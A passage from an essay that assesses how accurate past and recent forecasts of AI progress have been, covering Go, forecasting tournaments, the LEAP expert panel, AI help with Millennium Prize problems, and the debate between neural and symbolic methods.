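Deep learning enthusiasts probably ticked them together, so the true share may have been higher, but it cannot have exceeded 35.5 percent.

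However, the experts did take neural networks seriously. The average respondent ticked between four and five options, so if respondents had chosen at random, each option would have got about 28 percent. Neural networks did clearly better than that and logic did worse, which suggests that few people still expected logic alone to lead to human-level AI. Respondents had no strong view about which approach would win, which was defensible at the time because AlexNet had shown only that neural networks were good at classifying photographs.

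Müller and Bostrom gave little weight to the list of methods. They had chosen the options from many sources, partly to make respondents think about what HLMI would involve before giving a date. Some respondents also seem to have answered carelessly. About 30 ticked "no method will ever contribute", but only seven answered "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of existing.

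Müller and Bostrom found no meaningful connection between the approaches respondents selected and the dates they gave for high-level machine intelligence. If respondents had based their dates on a particular route to it, those who favoured different routes should have given different dates. Most were probably relying on a general impression of progress instead.

### Computer Go

The board game Go shows how a change of method can upset a forecast of timing. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰ or 10³⁶⁰ ways to play. Chess has about 35 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 80 turns. Chess programs could also estimate who was winning by counting the pieces, but Go programs had no similarly simple guide. After Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told the New York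 Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go.

Go programs got much better after 2006, when Rémi Coulom and others found a way to choose moves without a rule for judging positions. Their programs played out thousands of partly random games from each promising position and chose the moves that won most often. Nick Bostrom noted in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that programs had been improving by about one rank a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. In the spring of 2014, Coulom's program beat a strong professional with a head start of four stones. He told Wired that it might be ten more years before a program could win without a head start, but that he did not like making predictions.

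It took less than two years. AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Like earlier programs, AlphaGo played out simulated games, but it also used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. The first network had learned from about 30 million positions in games between people. When DeepMind tested AlphaGo against the best earlier programs, it won 494 of 495 games.

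Coulom and Bostrom reasonably estimated how fast the existing method was improving, but their forecasts were wrong because another method overtook it. By the end of 2014, two research groups had shown that neural networks could predict strong players' moves surprisingly well, so a forecaster who followed the research could have shortened the estimate a year before AlphaGo's first victory. Money mattered too, since the version that beat the European champion ran on more than a thousand processors, far more than Coulom had.

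These remarks show that a change of method can prove experts too pessimistic about timing, though they come from only a few people, and writers repeat them because they turned out wrong. Schank may have made the same mistake in 1984. He told the panel that ten years earlier he had expected to finish his work in a decade, but that it might now take more than fifty years. Much of that work aimed to get programs to understand stories, and within forty years neural networks could discuss stories quite well.

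### Why hype was easier to judge than method

Experts judged hype and funding better than they judged methods, but the difference was smaller than McDermott's reputation suggests. In 1984, the idea of a funding collapse was at least familiar enough to have a name, and a conference had a whole session on it. The possibility that neural networks might displace symbolic AI did not come up.

A bust is easier to predict than a method, partly because booms in other fields provide a track record. A mathematician in the audience pointed out that universities could not produce enough mathematicians in the early 1960s, but by the end of the decade many could not find jobs in mathematics. Aerospace had been through a similar cycle. He predicted that AI would probably have a bust too, that some of the people in the room or their students would lose their places, and that the field would survive and grow.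 This was more accurate than what most of the panel said, and it required no knowledge of AI. There is no equally simple way to predict which method will succeed. Forecasters may be able to infer from history that a favoured approach will eventually lose its place, but not which of a dozen rivals will replace it.

The people with the most inside knowledge also had the most at stake. Ohlander was defending his agency's programme, and John McDermott had built the system that was widely cited as a success. The participants in DARPA's neural network study stood to gain from the funding it recommended, but they still expected neural networks to fill only a niche.

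Chandrasekaran came closest to connecting the two kinds of forecast. He complained that people looked at existing systems and concluded that they needed only more of the same, such as 30,000 rules or 50,000 frames, on faster machines. DARPA's plan was close to this, and it failed for roughly the reason he gave. But he thought the answer was a better theory of how to represent and use knowledge, and he expected the next four or five years to be among the most exciting for that research.

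## How accurate have recent forecasts of AI progress been?

A historian judging a forecast from the 1960s or 1980s has to decide what "a visible future" or "not very likely" meant. Since 2022, AI experts and others have given numerical forecasts in several studies, with deadlines and rules for deciding what happened. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, although some predicted a single year's progress well.

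### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and try to change each other's minds. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The others were superforecasters, most of whom had finished in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency.

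The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* is the organisers' first scoring of the forecasts, published once 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
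| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Neither group thought any of the four outcomes was more likely than not. For Olympiad gold, the experts' Brier score is (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

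If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures would imply about 1 in 500. But the same improvements in language models contributed to all four results. Someone who underestimated those improvements was likely to be wrong about all of them, so the table is closer to evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones.

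The participants were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed about 0.01 million.

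Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals typically failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which "no change" is a good guess. Superforecasters had earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, where predicting little change is often right, and they may have done the same with AI. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but a median can't remove an error that most people share.

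### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI researchers, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). About 40 percent are computer scientists and 35 percent work on policy, which means many do not build AI. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

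One question was about FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 75 percent of them by 2030, and only 23 percent of the experts expected it to solve 90 percent or more. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) puts the best score at 94 percent by September 2026, over four years before the deadline. Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, was more optimistic than most of its members but had forecast only 32 percent for the end of 2026.

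Forecasts about programming became outdated even faster. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of a set of very hard coding problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader of that article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33 percent meant five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and three between them. The jump was therefore smaller than it looks, but the score still reached the level that the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030.

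In April and May 2026, the panel forecast how long a task AI would be able to complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that eighteen days later METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

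The median expert also gave 2030 as the date by which AI would have an even chance of managing eight-hour tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast for 2026. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours in another nine months, by the autumn of 2027. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they did not compare their two answers. The superforecasters' median date was 2028, which requires much less of a slowdown.

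The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). LEAP defined it as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

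These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered only 80 percent likely. Given that assumption, the experts put the chance at 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Without it, the chances are roughly:

by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%

by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The date at which AGI becomes as likely as not is therefore about 2057, not 2050. (This is approximate, because medians from many people do not combine exactly.)

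Strictly speaking, the question was when most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI existed, and questions about what a panel will say are easy to misread. In 2025 LEAP asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23 percent. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, but the institute later reworded that description. If every expert had been certain that 23 of 100 panelists would choose "rapid", 28 "slow" and 49 "moderate", the average answer would still have been 23 percent, although none of them expected "rapid" to be the most common choice.

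### Two Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts how likely it was that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers of 10 percent by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, and a quarter gave at least 50 percent for 2030.

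A year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model found the solution. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge worked out the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

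AI had helped to solve two of the six remaining problems more than a year before LEAP's first deadline. However, the official answer for 2027 may still be "no", because LEAP's rules require credible reports from the Clay institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. Help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five specialists judge AI's contribution to be original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI.

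The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider a solution only if it appeared in a suitable publication at least two years earlier and mathematicians generally accept it. Even if the two-year wait had started on the day of OpenAI's announcement, it would not end until September 2028. For the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier, the institute made its decision seven years after publication. A delay that long would make Navier–Stokes miss the 2030 deadline too.

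LEAP's rules mention reports, not the prize, so the institute could perhaps satisfy them before it awards the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". But the institute does not declare the problem solved. It expects an arduous journey to "rigorous human understanding" and defends its unhurried evaluation.

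The experts' score depends heavily on what the question counts as a "yes". If the answer for 2027 is "no", the median forecast of 10 percent gets an excellent Brier score of 0.1² = 0.01. If LEAP had asked only whether AI would help to find a correct proof by then, the answer would have been "yes", and the same forecast would have gotten a poor score of 0.9² = 0.81.

Some forecasters took this into account. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that he gave only 2 percent for 2027 because of the two-year rule, but 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. A low forecast for 2027 is therefore weak evidence that someone doubted AI's ability. Even 20 percent for 2030 is ambiguous, because someone could have reached it by seeing a 40 percent chance that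 AI would find a proof by 2028 and a 50 percent chance that the proof would then be accepted in time (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2).

The experts' written reasons are easier to judge. Many who gave low forecasts thought that such work needs deep new concepts and that current language models only match patterns, so the models could not do it. Several wrote that AI would need "entirely new architectures", and some suggested combining neural networks with symbolic methods. Most who gave high forecasts expected gradual improvements in language models to be enough, especially if the models worked with mathematicians and proof-checking software.

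The Riemann proof came about in much that way. Alpöge guided the approach, Claude did much of the work near the end, and proof-checking software confirmed the result. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the Navier–Stokes solution also came from mathematicians and AI models working together. Outsiders cannot tell how far OpenAI's unreleased model departs from earlier designs. But Claude is a large language model, so the experts who thought such models could not help solve a problem of this kind were wrong, and they had based their forecast of timing on that mistake.

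The experts also disagreed about whom to believe. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Experts with low forecasts mostly ignored this or dismissed it as company talk. One instead quoted the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. OpenAI's solution came about two months after the end of Hassabis's range. He was forecasting his own company's project, so he was not exactly right, but his forecast was a much better guide to what AI was about to do than the president's statement.

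Other forecasts of AI in mathematics did not depend on the Clay institute's procedure, and some were much further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, part of the series led by Katja Grace, in which the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035 from only 17 people. Its criteria were also harder to meet, because the AI had to work independently and its proof had to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

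### Forecasts for 2025

One group's forecasts of test scores were about right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. These were the main results:

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
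| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named computers or advancing technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

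The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they did not expect progress to be slow. Most had heard about the survey from its organiser, AI Digest, through posts on X or a newsletter. Many worked in AI, but few had more than five years of experience.

Many forecasters also had an advantage because they answered after some of the progress had occurred. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks 413 forecasters, 275 of whom answered after the announcement. For them, a forecast of 40 percent meant predicting a rise of 16 points instead of 38.

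Forecasting only a year ahead also helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation. LEAP's experts were looking about as far ahead when they expected 14 percent on hard coding problems in 2026. Respondents to the 2025 survey were probably more willing to believe that recent gains would continue, and they happened to be right. If progress had stalled that year, the same willingness would have made their forecasts too high.

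### Why most forecasts were too slow

In October 2026 Todd compared the previous 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, by a small margin. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months.

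Todd attributes some of his errors to the trend being exponential rather than linear. If a benchmark score starts at 2 percent and doubles every six months, it reaches 32 percent after two years. Someone who saw it rise from 2 to 4 percent and expected another two points every six months would have forecast 10 percent. The example best fits new and difficult tests, because doubling has to stop as the score approaches 100 percent. Todd also hedged between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it, and the faster trend continued.

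But scoring forecasts before their deadlines makes forecasters seem to underestimate progress more than they do. LEAP's forecast of 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030 was already too low in 2026. The median expert also expected driverless vehicles to provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, but if this is too high, nobody can show it until 2030. If half of a large set of forecasts for 2030 are too low and half are too high, someone who scores them in 2026 will find only examples that are too low.

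A fairer test uses only forecasts whose deadlines have passed. The 2022 tournament's forecasts were too low on all three language benchmarks. The survey for 2025 was about right on test scores but much too low on revenue. Todd reports that most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7 percent. On this evidence, forecasters still look too cautious, but less so than the most striking examples from 2026 suggest.

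Simon, Good and Minsky were too optimistic in the 1960s, but forecasters began making the opposite mistake well before modern language models. Most of the Dartmouth audience of 2006 was probably too pessimistic, and so were leading forecasts about Go.

The comparison is also partly between different kinds of people, since the famous early forecasts came from a few leaders and LEAP's come from hundreds of experts. LEAP's closest early counterpart is Michie's 1972 poll, whose median forecast of human-level AI in 50 years was not obviously too optimistic. The closest counterparts of Simon and Minsky are the heads of AI companies, who also tend to be too optimistic, but so far by months rather than decades. The deadlines for most of their boldest forecasts, of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, have not yet passed.

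### From test scores to wider effects

Forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores did not always underestimate its effects on the world, but some of their largest errors were underestimates of revenue. People in the survey for 2025 often assumed that AI companies' revenue would double or triple in a year. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about 4.8 times. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

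The same survey's forecast of public concern about AI was three times the actual level. Some respondents had expected job losses and safety worries to attract much more attention than they did. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on total output or employment by late 2026, although its progress in mathematics exceeded expectations.

Forecasts about dangerous abilities were no better than guessing. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for acting autonomously, and 30 percent for helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives an average Brier score of:

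(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3 ≈ 0.26

That is about what someone would get by answering 50 percent each time. The biggest error was about weapons. Many respondents doubted that models could meaningfully help people with only basic training, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met that standard. OpenAI assigns these ratings itself, so forecasters had to predict the company's judgement as well as the models' abilities.

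Test scores are an imperfect guide partly because tests are simpler and more orderly than real work. RE-Bench gives a model a few separate research problems and clear feedback, while a real AI project can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Physical and legal obstacles also slow the use of AI. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because a driverless taxi service has to satisfy regulators city by city. He expected such services to provide 2.2 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3 percent.

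Short-term accuracy is also little help in deciding whom to trust about long-term risks. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risk of human extinction or other existential catastrophes. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers LEAP's ninth survey, which asks about catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of humanity. Good forecasts of next year's test scores would be weak evidence that someone's answer to that question is right.

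LEAP's panelists have somewhat raised their ratings of AI's likely effect on society by 2040. On their scale, 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. These changes are small, but someone can expect AI to pass difficult tests sooner and, without contradiction, still expect society to adopt it slowly.

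Forecasters who follow AI closely now disagree by more than a decade. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one leading company. All the contributors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

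Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects full automation to take longer. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040. He also gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029.

Better test scores may not settle this dispute. Epoch AI explains that a crucial difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. The AI Futures Project suggested that the accuracy of the benchmark forecasts in the survey for 2025 would "naively" put human-level AI on track for 2030, the survey's median date. But people who expected it later were about as accurate as those who expected it by 2030, including on the benchmarks.

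## Could today's views about AI methods be wrong in a similar way?

Some LEAP experts misjudged how soon AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem because they doubted that language models could do it. Many researchers similarly expect today's neural networks to fall short of human-level AI. They may be repeating Minsky's mistake about networks with several layers, but Dreyfus was right to have equally sweeping doubts about hand-written rules for language.

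### What researchers told the AAAI

The best evidence of how common these doubts are comes from AAAI (2025), a report on the future of the field by 24 experienced researchers. The association also surveyed its wider community and got 475 replies. About a fifth were from students, 67 percent from people working mainly in academia and 19 percent from people in corporate research. Seventy-six percent said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

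Journalists have made this result sound more like a vote for symbolic AI than it was. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, first published in *Nature*, the association asked whether neural networks alone would be enough. The question was actually about scaling current approaches, and someone who expects a new kind of neural network to succeed could answer no to it. Many respondents seem to hold that view. Asked how to make AI more factual, 73 percent of those who answered rated research on new neural-network architectures as important, a higher share than for any other approach.

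Another question did concern symbols. It asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require:

| Minimum share of symbolic techniques | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 25 percent or less | 38.2% |
| About half | 37.0% |
| 75 percent or more | 24.8% |

The last two rows add up to the 61.8 percent who thought at least half was necessary. Only about 55 percent of the sample answered the questions on reasoning, so the 61.8 percent were roughly 160 people, or a third of all respondents. Nobody seems to have chosen anything between 25 and 50 percent, which suggests that the form offered a fixed set of answers with 50 percent in the middle.

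People often choose the middle option when a question is unclear, as this one was. If a language model writes and runs a ten-line program to do a calculation, nearly all the computing happens in the neural network, but the program does all the work that has to be exact. A respondent could reasonably put the symbolic share at 1 percent or at 50 percent.

The sample also leans towards people with reasons to doubt neural networks. The AAAI's conference was long the home of symbolic AI, and the report notes that academics do not build the leading models. The respondents may still be right, but a survey of staff at AI companies might have produced a very different figure.

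In 1980 the leading researchers, the main funder and the textbooks all favoured symbolic AI. Now most of the money goes to neural networks, but most of the researchers in this survey doubt that scaling them will be enough. Either the companies backing neural networks or the researchers who doubt scaling could therefore share a mistaken view.

### Neural networks as the new orthodoxy

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is the best-known critic to argue that the companies are wrong. His technical argument resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's. A program that contains the equation y = 3x + 2 gives the right answer for any x. A neural network learns from examples, and Marcus thinks it generalises poorly beyond them. If every example has x between 1 and 10, a network can fit them perfectly and still be far off when x is 1,000, because many curves pass through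 the same points.

Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit variables, structured representations and database-like records of individual things. He says he warned in 2001 that networks without such records would overgeneralise. He considers this overgeneralisation the source of today's hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact.

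Marcus also makes an institutional argument. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he blames Geoffrey Hinton for "fostering an intellectual monoculture". By his account, Hinton told a G7 audience in 2018 that combining neural networks with symbols was like adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Marcus also quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote that funding had gone "almost exclusively in the pure connectionist direction". Hao was mainly concerned that researchers were losing the means to find out whether Marcus is right.

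Others share parts of this worry. According to TechSpot, Stuart Russell, who contributed to the AAAI report, told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling had seemed "misplaced" to him. Rodney Brooks, the robot builder who criticised symbolic AI in the 1980s, chaired the report's chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. Of the 36 percent of respondents who answered the chapter's questions, 74 percent agreed that hype was driving the direction of AI research. The chapter acknowledges that people who care about hype were probably more likely to answer.

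Marcus's own forecasts have a mixed record. He argued in 2022 that more data and computing power in the initial training of language models would not be enough to fix their reasoning. That claim is defensible, because companies have since added other kinds of training and let models use software tools. But Marcus (2024) wrote in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI "will soon flame out". Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic had $100 billion in combined annualised revenue.

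In 2025 he wrote in The New York Times' *How to Rethink A.I* that scaling's luck had started to run out. His evidence was that the model Grok 4 had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better. This is hard to interpret, because diminishing returns are normal. Suppose every tenfold increase in training removes 30 percent of a model's errors. A model that gets half its answers wrong would then improve as follows:

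100 times the training: 50% × 0.7² ≈ 25% wrong

10,000 times the training: 50% × 0.7⁴ ≈ 12% wrong

Each improvement is smaller than the last and costs far more, but the model never stops improving. A company might still decide to stop paying, so a boom could end even though the method hasn't reached a limit.

Marcus wrote in *Game over, man* (November 2026), after technology shares had fallen, that the AI bubble seemed to have "finally popped". Even if he is right about the market, current methods could still lead to human-level AI. The expert-system market could have collapsed for similar reasons even if expert systems had been the right route to it.

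### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the 2024 Turing Award, thinks AI researchers have made the opposite mistake for seventy years. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that they keep building human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first but later stops helping and even gets in the way. He argued that breakthroughs eventually come from general methods that take advantage of more computing power.

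He attributes the pattern to the length of research projects. Suppose a program with hand-written knowledge performs as well as a simpler, more general program with eight times the computing power, and the computing power available for a given price doubles every two years. The simpler program catches up after three doublings, or six years. A researcher with a three-year grant therefore gets better results by adding the knowledge, and so does the next researcher, although the field as a whole would have done better to work on the general method.

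Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, programs that relied on search, learning or both outperformed programs built around researchers' understanding of the task. He recalls that the chess researchers whose approach lost dismissed Deep Blue's victory as "brute force" and said it was not how people played.

Sutton objects to knowledge that people write in by hand, rather than to symbolic AI as a whole. He sees search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing. Search was a central technique of symbolic AI, and Deep Blue was a symbolic program in most respects. Sutton wants AI that can "discover like we can" rather than AI that contains what people have already discovered, so his principle could even count against language models, which start by learning from an enormous amount of human writing.

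The record since 2025 mostly favours him over the doubters. Within two years of the AAAI's survey, AI had helped to solve two Millennium Prize problems. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on an open problem for several weeks when he learned that Claude had solved it. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". Most symbolic researchers in the 1980s did not respond this way to a single result.

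However, Sutton picked four fields in which computers can easily score an answer or generate practice games. His argument may apply less well where feedback is scarce, such as in running a company. It also requires computing to keep growing, and much of the recent growth has come from higher spending rather than cheaper chips. Marcus (2026) writes in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that Anthropic reportedly spent $10 billion on developing the Claude 5.5 models. Another hundredfold increase would bring that to $1 trillion, so further growth on that scale would have to come mostly from better hardware or more efficient training.

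People who call an AI method incapable in principle are sometimes right. Minsky and Papert were wrong about networks with several layers, but critics were right that hand-written rules would never capture ordinary language. Defenders of symbolic AI could have dismissed those critics by arguing that such claims are usually wrong, so that argument is a bad reason to dismiss similar claims now. The history shows only that such claims need better evidence than the method's current failures.

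### Which of the old conditions have returned?

In the 1970s one office paid for most American AI research. Today many companies and investors pay for it, but they mostly back the same approach, so funding is again concentrated. Marcus complains that the companies use very similar techniques and training data. If so, their errors are highly correlated, and their agreement on scaling is little more evidence than one company's view would be.

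Funding does depend more on results now, because AI companies have to persuade customers to pay every month, whereas ARPA did not need its laboratories to sell anything. But commercial success is weaker evidence than it seems, and people inferred too much from XCON's. The inference is safer for language models, which have succeeded at a far wider range of tasks, but customers still only test whether a product is useful today.

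As in the symbolic era, supporters of one method have some control over how AI researchers are trained. The AAAI panel reports that more researchers now work in companies because the necessary hardware is easier to get there, which raises questions about how universities will keep students and hire staff. If the trend continues, most people who learn to build frontier models will learn from employers committed to the same method.

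But students today are much less likely to miss the alternatives than students who learned AI from the textbooks of the early 1980s. Engineers still use logical reasoning programs to verify computer chips, and the first main chapter of the AAAI report, on reasoning, covers these programs in detail. *Nature* reports that interest in neurosymbolic AI has risen sharply since about 2021, based on counts of papers by Brandon Colelough of the University of Maryland.

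The definition of AI has narrowed too, at least in public. Brooks's chapter criticises the use of "AI" as if it were a single thing, and borrows a comparison with a language whose only word for bicycles, trucks and nuclear submarines is "vehicle". In a panel discussion summarised by the Computing Community Consortium, an American group that promotes computing research, Danks said there was a lot of "boundary policing" over what counts as AI. Still, nobody has pushed symbolic researchers out of the field the way its leaders once excluded pattern recognition. Symbolic researchers hold senior posts in the AAAI and helped to write its report.

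Today's views about AI methods most resemble those of the symbolic era in how people explain failures. When Cyc failed, its builders could always say that it needed more facts. When image generators drew hands with six fingers, some researchers blamed a lack of data or computing power, according to Scientific American, while others saw a basic inability to generalise. Hinton told Hao in 2020 that GPT-3 was a thousand times smaller than the brain and that deep learning would "be able to do everything". GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the ratio is closer to 570, but by either figure the model is so much smaller than the brain that people can still blame its failures on size.

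However, companies can test this excuse fairly quickly. If a model fails because it is too small or has too little training, later models should fail less, and new ones usually arrive within months. Progress overtook some of the LEAP forecasters' expectations for 2030 within a year. Nobody could test Cyc's excuse as cleanly, because writing a few million more rules took decades.

Critics of neural networks can explain away successes just as easily. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but compared it to Deep Blue's victory, a use of brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else". He also stressed that an exceptional mathematician had guided the AI for months. That was true of this proof, but OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results a month earlier, most of them from a single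 prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

Public tests are the biggest improvement on the 1970s, when researchers could not agree on whether ARPA's speech programs had succeeded. However, a test can only compare methods that someone has built. AlexNet needed two graphics cards and less than a week of training to beat the established methods in 2012. If a new approach needs billions of dollars of computing before it outperforms language models, its supporters will struggle to build and test it at that scale. They could try to outperform existing methods on a small scale first, but neural networks did poorly on the small datasets of 2005.

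This is probably the best reason to worry about a repeat of the symbolic era. It suggests that researchers might take a long time to notice a better method if one exists, not that neural networks are about to fail or that symbolic methods would do better.

### Who gets the credit for a hybrid?

Some of the best recent systems combine neural networks with symbolic software, so both sides can claim them. They divide the work in several ways:

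- **Tools.** A language model turns a question into a short program, the computer runs the program, and the model explains the result.
- **Guided search.** A neural network picks out promising moves, and a search program works through what could follow. AlphaGo did this.
- **Symbolic training data.** Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry trained a neural network on geometry problems that a symbolic program had generated.
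- **Separate perception and reasoning.** A neural network recognises the objects in a picture, and a symbolic program answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one.

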